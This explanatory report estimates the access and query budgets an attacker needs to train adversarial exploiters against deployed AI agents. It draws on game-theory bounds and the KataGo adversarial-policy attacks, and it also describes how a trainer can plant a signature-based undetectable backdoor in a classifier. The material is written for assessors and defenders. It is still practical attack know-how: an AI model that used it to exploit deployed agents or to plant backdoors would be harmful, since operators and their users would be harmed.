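# How Much Access an Attacker Needs to Train an Exploiter Against a Deployed AI Agent

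## Exploiters, deployed agents and the kinds of access an attacker can have

An exploiter is an agent trained to beat or profit from one particular agent, usually without being good at the task in general. An agent here is a program that chooses a series of actions to do something like play a game, bargain over a price, place orders on an exchange or handle someone's email. This report calls the agent under attack the target agent. Research papers often call it the "victim" and call the exploiter an "adversarial policy". The resources needed to train an exploiter depend heavily on what access the attacker has to the target agent.

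The name "exploiter" goes back to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced a program that had reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained main agents to win against everyone and, alongside them, "exploiter agents" to expose the main agents' flaws. Those exploiters helped the main agents improve, while an attacker trains the same kind of opponent to exploit a deployed agent's flaws for their own gain.

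### How a weak player can beat a strong one

An exploiter can beat a champion without playing at champion level if the game is not transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, and much richer games contain the same kind of cycle. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an exploiter that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, at settings where KataGo outplays the best humans. Most amateurs could beat the exploiter. Wang and colleagues treat this cycle as the mark of a real exploit, because an attacker could also beat KataGo by training a better Go program, which would reveal no particular weakness in KataGo.

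An earlier experiment, in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), shows where such a win can come from. It used two simulated humanoid robots, one of which tries to run past the other to a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of episodes. The exploiter stopped it in 86%, without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in contorted positions. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a constant. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it beat the exploiter in 99% of episodes. So the exploiter had been winning almost entirely through what the runner observed, rather than by getting in the way. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this game, so strange behavior alone was not enough.

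In game theory, exploitability measures this kind of weakness. The best response to an agent is the strategy that scores highest against it, and the agent's exploitability is the gap between what perfect play would earn and what the agent earns against that strategy. Suppose a target agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a round against it, while always playing rock loses 0.1 and always playing scissors loses 0.2. Perfect play earns 0 and the target loses 0.3 a round to paper, so its exploitability is 0.3. The exploiter that always plays paper is still a very weak player, because anyone who notices the habit can beat it every round by playing scissors.

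Results against ordinary opponents can badly understate how much an exploiter can win from an agent. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play Leduc, a small test version of poker. A near-optimal general player won 0.72 points a game from it, while an exploiter trained against that one agent won about 2.2, close to the theoretical maximum of about 2.4. The game was tiny and the target weak, but the same problem applies to rating ladders, which record how an agent does against the opponents it happens to meet. KataGo's project site, for example, rates its networks on games between varied networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but all the opponents are other versions of KataGo.

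Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit. That measure is more useful to someone defending a deployed agent, since almost any agent in a complex game has some flaw.

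### Why a fixed policy makes the attack ordinary reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. A reward is a number that scores what happened, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation onward.

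A fixed policy is one that does not change while the attacker learns. It may still be random, like the rock-paper-scissors player above, as long as the probabilities stay put. Gleave and colleagues start from a two-player game in which the next state s′ depends on the current state s, the exploiter's action a and the target agent's action b. If the target's policy π is fixed, b is no longer a free choice by a second player. It is a random draw whose odds in each state stay the same, whether or not the attacker knows them yet, and it can be averaged away:

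P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The left side contains only one player's action. The exploiter's reward simplifies in the same way, leaving a single-player decision process in which the target agent is part of the environment, just as gravity is. The attacker therefore needs no special theory of opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the targets.

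Knowing the rules of the game gives the attacker P, but P′ also contains π, which the attacker does not know. Access matters so much because the attacker has to learn about π by sampling, and every sample is a request to the target agent.

A query is one request that the target agent answers. It may be a network evaluation (one input through the neural network), a move, or a message in a conversation. When KataGo searches 4,096 positions before playing a stone, one move takes thousands of network evaluations, so a count of queries means little without its unit. An episode is one complete game, negotiation or task played with the target agent. The query budget is the number of queries or episodes that an attacker is able or allowed to use.

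The reduction still holds when some information is hidden, but it becomes more complicated. In poker, part of the state is the other player's cards, and a legitimate exploiter must act without seeing them. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter guessed those cards during its search, using the target's policy to work out which hands were likely. This requires more access than just playing against the target, because the attacker must be able to find out how the target would have played hands it may not hold.

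A deployed target may stay fixed while an attacker trains against it. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. In a public example from games, Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* told players that AlphaStar would not learn from its games on StarCraft II's European ladder. If an agent did keep learning, P′ would change while the exploiter trained, and older samples would gradually become less useful.

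### Levels of access, from most to least

Each level of access includes the ones below it. Someone who holds the weights, for example, can also evaluate the agent, play against it and record the games. The known attack that uses the fewest resources at one level therefore sets an upper limit on the resources needed at every higher level.

White-box access means the attacker can read the target's weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the intermediate values the network computes for a given input). Anyone can get this access to KataGo, a deployed agent, because its latest networks are free to download from the project's site. An attacker with the weights can calculate which small change to the input would most change the output, or start the exploiter as a copy of the target's network.

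With gray-box access, the attacker can evaluate the target on any input and see its full output, but cannot read the weights. A Go network's main outputs are a probability for each possible next move, from the policy head, and an estimate of the chance of winning from the position, from the value head. Wang and colleagues limited their Go attack to gray-box access even though KataGo's weights were public. Paid interfaces to language models can come close to this level of access. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's paid service would return the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that its Gemini model chose, along with the probabilities of the top alternatives. Full gray-box access would give the probabilities of all possible tokens.

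An attacker with black-box access sees only what the target does during play. Lichess, a free chess server, lets programs hold accounts that accept challenges and play rated or casual games. The attacker can reach an interesting position only by steering the game there, and then sees the one move the program plays, not what else it might have played. An attacker would have had even less access to AlphaStar on the ladder. It played a small number of games anonymously under normal matchmaking, so an attacker could not challenge it or know for certain when they were playing it.

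An attacker can learn from recorded games without querying the target. The public archive *Orbit Wars episodes (strong-player replays)* holds more than 35,000 complete games between highly rated agents from a 2026 programming competition. Another, *IJCAI-2026 Chinese Standard Mahjong*, contains the games of a competition's 16 finalists and labels the seat each program occupied, which makes it easy to train an imitation of a single program. Such an imitation is called a surrogate, and the attacker attacks it in place of the target. Archives are limited because they only record how an agent handled the opponents it met, and an exploiter tends to win in positions that ordinary opponents never produce.

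An attacker with the least access has only a similar agent to work with. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of someone who writes malware to evade a company's detector but cannot test it on that detector first. The attacker has to develop the attack on something comparable and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target.

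### The trouble with "black-box"

Papers use "black-box" for different levels of access, so a query count from one setting can be badly misleading in another. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes the typical black-box attacker as seeing the network's full output on as many chosen inputs as they like. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still calls a classifier a black box when every query returns a score for every class. Wang and colleagues call this level of access gray-box. Gleave and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who sees only the target's actions, not the probabilities behind them.

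The term "gray-box" can also mislead. For example, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies it to an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. By the definitions above, that attacker has white-box access.

Some uses of "black-box" don't fit on a single scale of access. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) denies its black-box attacker the weights, the architecture and the training rewards, but lets the attacker read the full state of the environment and, in single-agent tasks, slightly alter the target's inputs. Very few attackers of a deployed agent could alter its inputs this way. In work on language-model agents, *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses "black-box" to mean that the attacker can only send queries to the whole agent, and points out that competing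 methods assume the attacker can see the agent's full output or its token probabilities.

Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the target, how detailed the answers are, and the quantity and quality of the attacker's initial data, rather than using the single label "black-box". They also found papers that compared a new attack with older ones designed for less access. When they gave an older method the same access as the new one, a claimed improvement disappeared. It is safer to ignore the label and read a paper's description of what its attacker can see.

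### Placing an agent on the scale

An assessor can classify most agents by asking five questions, the first of which is whether an attacker can download a copy. If so, the other answers matter much less, because queries to a private copy take only computing time and nobody can meter them. This is true even if the attacker can only play against the deployed agent. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the exploit from games against a downloaded copy of KataGo, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. Suya and colleagues also describe models that run on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, which protects the weights but still allows unlimited queries.

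Whether a model's API returns token probabilities can change over time. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the newest models did not. Another post there, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describes the feature failing on models where it had worked until that day. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models. These are users' reports, but a single request is enough to check whether a model currently returns probabilities.

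The assessor should also find out whether an outsider can choose the starting position. According to API Evangelist's catalogue, Lichess's challenge interface has a field for a custom starting position. If a bot accepts such challenges, an attacker can repeatedly give it the same position and count its replies. For a move that the bot plays 20% of the time, 400 repetitions estimate the probability with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. An interface that returned probabilities would give the figure in a single query. Choosing the position therefore gives an attacker with play-only access some of the information that gray-box access would provide, but it takes many more queries.

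An agent's operator often doesn't control whether its games are published. DeepMind released all of AlphaStar's ladder replays itself, but the Orbit Wars archive exists because a third party scraped the competition's interface. Finding out whether an agent's games are available therefore means checking the platform and anyone who plays there and keeps records.

Finally, agents differ in whether and how often they change. According to KataGo's site, 958 networks have been uploaded since the public training run began in November 2020, about three a week, and in August 2026 the project began moving to a different network architecture. OpenAI lists dated model versions, such as one from November 2025 with a shutdown announced for April 2027, alongside names ending in "latest" that can be switched to a newer model. A product built on the dated version gives an attacker well over a year of a nearly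 fixed policy. The time between updates matters relative to the time needed to train an exploiter, though an update makes the attacker start over only if it removes the flaw.

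## Counting queries and estimating the least an attack needs

The time it takes to train an exploiter is one of four resources an attack uses. A method can need little of one and a lot of another, so an assessor should record each separately.

| Account | What it counts | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps in training | Steps the exploiter takes in the real game or task while it learns | A simulator that stands in for the game |
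| Target queries in training | Requests the target agent answers while the exploiter learns | Recorded games, or a surrogate |
| Target queries per step of the attack | Extra requests the attacker sends at each step once the attack is under way | Doing all the learning beforehand |
| Calendar time | Days from the first query to a working exploiter | Playing many games at once |

In an ordinary two-player game, environment steps and target queries rise together because the target answers every move. In other settings they can differ widely. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports every measure of access except calendar time for a set of attacks that slightly alter what a simulated robot sees. One of these attacks, SimBA, needs no training but sends the target 400 queries at every step. The paper's own method uses 800,000 target queries in training and none afterwards. A count of training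 queries alone would show zero for SimBA, even though it uses more queries in total than the paper's method once an attack runs past 2,000 steps. The paper's method also learns a simulator, which cuts environment steps from 800,000 to 160,000 but leaves the number of target queries unchanged.

How many days an attack takes depends on how fast the target answers and how many games the attacker can play at once. The 20 million time steps that Gleave and colleagues used against simulated robots would take about 230 days against a target that makes one move a second, or a little over two days with a hundred games running in parallel. A monthly update to the target might interrupt the slower attack but would usually come too late to stop the faster one.

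### The statistical floor

An attacker needs enough trials to tell a strategy's success from luck before they can be confident in it. This sets a minimum number of queries, which an assessor can estimate before anyone attacks.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors bot plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Always playing paper wins 40% of rounds, loses 30% and draws the rest, so it earns 0.1 points a round on average. Individual rounds vary much more than that, with a variance of 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.1² = 0.69. The average over n rounds has a standard error of √(0.69/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For an interval centered on 0.1 to exclude zero, the attacker needs

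n ≈ 1.96² × 0.69 / 0.1² ≈ 265 rounds

The edge is squared in this formula, so small edges take many more rounds to confirm. An edge of 0.01 takes roughly 26,000 rounds, about a hundred times as many as an edge of 0.1.

Even with 265 rounds, the measured average will fall below the true value of 0.1 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. An attacker who wants an 80% chance of a clear result needs about 540 rounds.

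To apply the formula to a real agent, an operator can measure the variance in logged episodes and plug in the smallest edge worth exploiting. The minimum number of episodes will be high where edges are small compared with the usual variation in results, as they often are in trading, and very low for a glaring flaw. An exploiter evenly matched with its target would have about a 3% chance of winning the first five games, so five straight wins would suggest a real edge. The exploiter that beat KataGo won nearly every game, so a handful of games would have been enough to show that it worked, and almost all of its training went into finding the strategy.

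An attacker can act on a hunch without reaching this minimum. Someone who always plays paper earns an average of 0.1 a round from the start, whether or not they can prove that the strategy works. Better access can also lower the minimum. The noise in this example comes from the bot's random choices, so an attacker who can read its move probabilities avoids it.

A similar calculation applies to a strategy that has never worked. If it succeeds with probability p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures in 300 trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the strategy succeeds less than about 1% of the time, if the trials were independent and the target did not change.

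This bound applies only to the strategies the tester tried. In Gleave and colleagues' running game, the random and limp blockers failed, but the exploiter succeeded. Trying many strategies once each can also miss an attack that always works. If one of 1,000 strategies always works, a tester who tries 300 of them at random has a 70% chance of missing it.

### The search floor

The number of episodes an attacker needs to find a winning strategy depends heavily on how much feedback they get along the way. Suppose an agent has a weakness that appears only after six exact moves, with ten choices for each move. There are 10⁶ possible sequences. If the attacker gets no feedback until the whole sequence is complete, they have to try sequences one by one, which takes up to a million episodes and about half a million on average. If they can see after each move whether it was right, they need at most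 ten tries per move, or 60 episodes in all.

Both figures assume that the right sequence works every time. If it works only 10% of the time, the attacker must see a sequence fail about 30 times to rule it out with 95% confidence (by the rule of three), which raises the million episodes to 30 million.

Feedback can come from a running score or a small concession in a negotiation. An attacker with gray-box access can also watch the target's estimate of its chance of winning. But that estimate may be a poor guide, because if the target misjudges a position, the estimate may stay high until the target has already lost.

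Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, restates an earlier result that combines the two floors. In the worst case, a learner needs a number of samples on the order of

min{A^H, |Π|, |X|·A} / ε²

Here A is the number of choices per move, H is the number of moves, |Π| is the number of strategies the learner is choosing among, |X| is the number of distinct situations, and ε is how far the learner's result may fall short of the best of those strategies. The 1/ε² factor gives the statistical floor, and the minimum gives the search floor.

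In the six-move example, A^H is a million. An attacker who has seen similar agents fail might have only 50 plausible plans, so |Π| would be 50. If each right move leads to a position the attacker can recognize, there are six positions worth exploring with ten moves in each, so |X|·A is 60. The search is short if any one of the three numbers is small.

This makes the search floor much harder to estimate than the statistical one. An assessor has to guess how deep an undiscovered weakness lies, how much feedback guides the attacker towards it and what the attacker already knows. An estimate of a million episodes depends on the assumption that the attacker starts with no useful ideas.

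### What choosing the starting point is worth

Reinforcement learning theory can help to show how much an attacker gains from being able to set up positions. It compares learners with different kinds of access:

- A learner with a generative model can name any situation and any action, and receives a random sample of what happens next.
- A learner with resets can return to any situation it has already reached and continue from there.
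- An episode-only learner has to start every episode from the beginning.

A bot that accepts custom starting positions gives an attacker something close to a generative model. Gray-box access gives more, because an attacker who also knows the game's rules needs only one query per position-move pair to calculate the exact odds of what follows.

The clearest results are for problems small enough to list every situation. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that a learner with a generative model can estimate the value of every action to within ε using on the order of

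N log(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples. N is the number of pairs of situation and action, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Doubling that number multiplies the samples by eight, and halving ε multiplies them by four.

Azar and colleagues also gave a lower bound of the same size. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the 2013 version of the proof of that bound. They prove a new lower bound for learners that decide in advance how often to sample each pair, and show that the same order of samples is enough to find a near-optimal strategy. For learners that adapt their sampling, the best lower bound they list differs only in its logarithmic factor.

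These formulas show how the number of queries grows, but an assessor can't use them to calculate how many an attack needs, because the constants in Zurek and Chen's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of nearly 100 million, ignoring logarithms.

In small problems of fixed length, an episode-only learner doesn't need far more data than one with a generative model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm for tasks with S situations, A actions and H steps that comes within ε of the best strategy after about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms. Each episode has H steps, so this amounts to SAH⁴/ε² samples, and in the worst case a learner with a generative model can't do better. The algorithm rates actions it has rarely tried optimistically, so it explores them without anyone placing it in the right situation.

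This result applies only when the learner can recognize a situation that comes up again, and the number of queries it needs grows with the number of situations, which is astronomically large in a game like Go. Chen and colleagues also note that nobody has yet proved an equally complete result for other standard settings, including tasks with no fixed end.

Resets can become much more valuable in large problems, where a learner has to generalize from situations it has seen to ones it has not. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies a learner that starts with a set of candidate value functions, one of which is correct. Under the correct function, an action's value equals its expected reward plus the average value of the next situation. An episode-only learner may see only one of the possible results of a given action in a given situation,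 so it struggles to tell whether a mismatch comes from a wrong candidate or from chance. A learner with resets can repeat the same action from the same situation and average the results.

Mhammedi and colleagues prove that such a learner can succeed with a manageable number of episodes if the problem has low coverability. This means that some fixed mix of situations and actions covers everything the possible strategies do, and no strategy visits any part of it vastly more often than the mix does. The best earlier guarantees for episode-only learners also needed much stronger assumptions about the candidate functions. This compares only known methods and doesn't prove that episode-only learners must fail. Mhammedi and colleagues' algorithm takes too much computation to be practical, but they also offer a more efficient one that works under stricter conditions.

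Some practical evidence also suggests that resets help. Mhammedi and colleagues point to Go-Explore, a program that returned to earlier states in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and far outperformed the best agents trained without resets.

Li proves a gap between access with resets and episode-only access. In Li's setting, the learner has a fixed list of strategies and must find one nearly as good as the best on the list. With resets, the number of samples needed depends on the list's spanning capacity, which measures how many different situations its strategies can reach. Li constructs a list for which an episode-only learner needs more samples than any polynomial in the spanning capacity.

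Choosing the starting point doesn't always help, even in large problems. Li's combined floor also applies to learners with a generative model, so a long sequence with no feedback can remain just as hard to find. Li also constructs a problem with low coverability in which a learner that can only compare strategies from a list needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with episode length, even with a generative model.

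Resets also add little if the target always gives the same reply to the same moves and the game involves no chance. An attacker can then return to any earlier position by replaying the moves that led to it, which takes at most one extra game. If the target varies its moves, the same replay may lead to a different position.

An assessor therefore can't assume that blocking custom starting positions will multiply the number of queries an attacker needs by a fixed factor. It is better to test how reliably an outsider can return to the same position through ordinary play.

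### Planted weaknesses that no tester can find

Some weaknesses would take more queries to find than any attacker could realistically make. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can deliberately build such a weakness into a model. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan-approval program. The company hides a backdoor in the program, then sells customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

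The construction uses digital signatures. A secret key lets its holder sign a message, and a matching public key lets anyone check the signature. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Practically every normal input fails this check, and the classifier handles it as usual. If the signature is valid, the trainer's code changes the answer.

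Someone with the secret key can activate the backdoor by slightly changing almost any input. Anyone else would have to forge a signature, which would take about 2¹²⁸ operations (roughly 3 × 10³⁸) at a common security level. Forging one is like the six-move example with no feedback, but with far more combinations.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them, although nobody has proved that they exist.
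- The trainer is malicious and keeps the key secret.
- The tester can send queries to the classifier but has only a realistic amount of computing power.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, so it doesn't directly cover agents that play games or carry out tasks. For some simple kinds of network, and under stronger cryptographic assumptions, they also construct backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who can read all the weights.

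The result means that an operator who buys a model can't rule out a planted weakness with any feasible number of clean tests. It matters much less for the threat from exploiters, because an outsider without the key can't find the weakness any more easily than the tester can. Seeing a few working examples of the signature backdoor doesn't help the outsider make new ones.

The theorem is also little guide to how hard accidental weaknesses are to find, since nobody designed them to stay hidden and they have no secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues draw this distinction, noting that anyone may be able to exploit the flaws that arise naturally in training. Reinforcement learning found the weaknesses in KataGo and in the simulated runner by building on partial successes, which a signature check doesn't give an attacker.

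## Attackers who can evaluate the agent on any input

Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo is the best-measured gray-box attack. They published the number of games, the computing time and the win rates, which is enough to estimate how many queries the attack used.

### Looking ahead with the target's own network

KataGo chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Each search step follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't reached before. The policy head's output guides which moves it follows, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the new position. KataGo then updates the average estimate for each move along that line, so later steps more often follow moves with higher averages. After the last step, it usually plays the move it has explored most.

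An exploiter needs to predict the particular mistakes of one opponent. Ordinary search is poorly suited to this because it assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the program itself would. At the target's turns, Wang and colleagues' adversarial tree search instead sends the position to KataGo's network and samples a move from the probabilities it returns. At its own turns, the exploiter searches more or less as usual. It can then find lines of play that work only because KataGo is likely to blunder. The method needs gray-box access because most of the positions it sends to KataGo's network exist only inside the search.

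Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the search, which differ in how exactly they reproduce KataGo's replies. Plain sampling evaluates KataGo's network once at each of KataGo's turns. The second version reproduces KataGo's option of averaging the network's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, which takes up to eight evaluations per turn. Full simulation runs KataGo's entire search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of search steps KataGo uses.

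The exploiter normally searched 600 steps before each move. About half of those steps call the target's network, according to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up study that attacked versions of KataGo with added defenses. That gives the following rough costs:

| Version of the search | What it assumes about KataGo | Target network evaluations per exploiter move |
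|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | It plays without search | About 300 |
| Symmetry averaging | It plays without search but averages over views of the board | Up to 2,400 |
| Full simulation | It searches, here with 4,096 steps | About 1.2 million |

Wang and colleagues trained their exploiters with plain sampling. Symmetry averaging did no better against a KataGo using 4,096 search steps. Full simulation helped a weaker exploiter against a KataGo using 8 search steps, raising its win rate from 15% with plain sampling to 88%. But when KataGo used 16 steps, that exploiter won only 8% of games even with full simulation. Full simulation made no difference for their strongest exploiter at up to 128 steps, the most they could feasibly test, because that exploiter already won so often with plain sampling.

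As a compromise, the attacker can save compute by simulating a much shallower search than the target uses. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which the exploiter had given up a certain win against a KataGo searching a million steps. Simulating 100 of those steps corrected three of the five mistakes, and simulating 100,000 corrected all five.

The exploiter modeled KataGo as playing without search, and this was accurate enough for it to beat a KataGo that searched thousands of positions per move. An assessor should therefore base a query estimate on the version of the agent that takes the least compute to run.

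### Practice against weaker targets

Since a gray-box attacker can't copy the target's weights, the exploiter started as a randomly initialized network. Such a network loses almost every game to KataGo, so it can learn almost nothing from wins and losses alone. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's extra training tasks, such as predicting which player will own each point on the board, so that the exploiter could learn from lost games. They also trained it against a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents.

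Wang and colleagues began the curriculum for their strongest exploiter with an early, very small KataGo network playing without search. Once the exploiter won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network, and it went through eleven networks this way. They then raised the last network's search budget in stages, from 2 steps a move to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate before each increase.

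Training an exploiter on a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents requires access to weaker versions of the agent. KataGo's developers publish its old networks, and anyone who runs a copy can reduce its search. Someone attacking a hosted agent may have access to only one version at one setting.

Tseng and colleagues found that an attacker often doesn't need earlier versions of the target if they can reduce its search. In one run, they moved an exploiter from an earlier version straight to the final version with 64 search steps, where it won 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. Lowering the final version to 4 search steps and gradually increasing the number worked better. They estimated that skipping the earlier version would have saved 420 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics chip running for a day). An assessor of a deployed agent should therefore check whether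 outsiders can reach a weakened form of it, such as a fast mode or a cheaper tier built on the same network.

Having the weights would not necessarily have made it easier to start training the exploiter. Tseng and colleagues also tried starting an exploiter as a copy of the KataGo network it was meant to beat. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other runs had clearly improved. They could not rule out later progress, but a strong Go player may be a poor starting point for learning a strategy that never appears in ordinary strong play.

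### The passing exploit and the cyclic exploit

The first exploit Wang and colleagues found depended on how Go games end. A game is over when both players pass, and the computer rules KataGo trained on then score the board as it stands. The exploiter secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as though it had won. The exploiter passed too, and KataGo's area didn't count because the stray stones were still in it.

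This exploiter won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. It stopped working once KataGo searched 32 steps or more. A simple script that played random legal moves as near the edge as possible won 45% of its games against KataGo without search when KataGo had the black stones. Because such scripts need no training, an operator who wants to test an agent should try a few of them before using reinforcement learning to train an exploiter.

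Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the attack against the patched program and found a more serious flaw. The new exploiter gets KataGo to form a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo's network badly misjudges such groups, typically estimating KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

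The cyclic exploiter won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. More search reduced its win rate, but slowly:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096, without the passing rule | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures could easily be off by 10 points because they come from so few games. They still show that search is not a practical defense here, since 10 million steps take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million steps per move. KataGo still chose the losing move in all five when given a billion steps.

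### Why 2% of the games took 14% of the computing

The two exploits had very different budgets:

| Training run | Games | GPU-days | Games per GPU-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing exploit | 91,800 | 20.4 | 4,500 |
| Cyclic exploit | 1.01 million | 2,223 | 450 |
| KataGo itself | 56.6 million | At least 15,881 | At most 3,600 |

Training the cyclic exploiter took 14% as much computing time as training KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. The percentages differ because the exploiter's curriculum ended with games against a KataGo that searched up to 131,072 steps before every move. At that setting, choosing a single KataGo move takes hundreds of times as many evaluations of KataGo's network as the exploiter's look-ahead does. The passing exploiter played only against a KataGo without search.

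An attacker running a private copy of the agent has to supply the compute for the agent's searches, but a hosted agent would run them on the operator's machines. GPU-days can therefore overstate how much compute an attacker would need against a hosted agent, and the number of games is a better measure of how much access they need.

The 14% figure also depends on a deliberately low estimate of KataGo's training compute. Tseng and colleagues later accounted for the deeper search in KataGo's more recent training games and estimated 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the figure to about 10%.

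An earlier version of the cyclic exploiter, trained with only part of the attack's full budget (1,206 GPU-days), already won 94% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps. Tseng and colleagues note that before reaching that point, the exploiter improved little for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An operator who ran the same attack as a test and stopped while the exploiter was barely improving would have concluded that search made KataGo safe.

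### Estimating the network evaluations

The published figures also allow an estimate of how many times the attack queried KataGo's network:

target network evaluations ≈ games × exploiter moves per game × target evaluations per exploiter move

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic exploiter for 545 million steps, counted so that each recorded move contributes one step every time the training uses it. They used each move at most four times and recorded only the exploiter's moves. If they used nearly every move four times, the exploiter played about 136 million moves, or 135 a game. With 300 target evaluations before each move, the total is

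1.01 million × 135 × 300 ≈ 41 billion

The true number is probably lower, because KataGo's software stores results and reuses them when a search returns to the same position. KataGo's developer estimates that this saves 20% to 50% of the computation in a search. If the exploiter's search saved as much, the attack evaluated KataGo's network between 20 and 33 billion times. That range excludes the evaluations KataGo made while choosing its own moves.

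Two assumptions could change the result noticeably. The first is that half the search steps call the target, which Tseng and colleagues give only as a rough figure. The second is the length of a game, because Wang and colleagues played about two thirds of the training games on boards smaller than the standard 19 by 19. An attack trained only on full-size boards would probably involve more moves per game.

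Even so, the estimate shows how much the choice of unit matters. The same attack took about a million games, which is 136 million target moves (assuming the two sides moved equally often) or tens of billions of network evaluations. An interface limited to a million network evaluations would allow only 25 to 50 of those games.

These queries also accounted for most of the exploiter's computation. One evaluation of the final KataGo network takes about 48 times as much arithmetic as one evaluation of the exploiter's much smaller network. In a search that divides its steps evenly between the two, roughly 98% of the arithmetic goes into running KataGo.

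The exploiter still queries KataGo's network after training, because it looks ahead before each move. Tseng and colleagues varied the amount of search for three later exploiters, playing them against targets that searched 512 steps. With the usual 600 search steps, the exploiters won 81% to 91% of their games. With 64 steps they won 55% to 91%, and with no search, which requires no extra queries, they won 13% to 29%. Cutting off gray-box access after training would therefore weaken these exploiters, but they would still win some games.

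### What happened after KataGo's developers patched it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. Within about five months, the original exploiter could not win any of 400 games against a new network that searched 1,600 steps.

Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47% of games against the patched network at 4,096 search steps, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 steps. The gains came much more slowly than in the original attack. The researchers extended the curve by eye and guessed that a 90% win rate might take about 10,000 GPU-days.

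Later attacks turned out to be much cheaper than that guess suggested. Tseng and colleagues started from the retrained exploiter and attacked two newer KataGo networks, each with more training on cyclic positions than the last:

| Target network | Additional GPU-days | Win rate at 4,096 search steps | Win rate with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 steps |
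| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 steps |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 steps |

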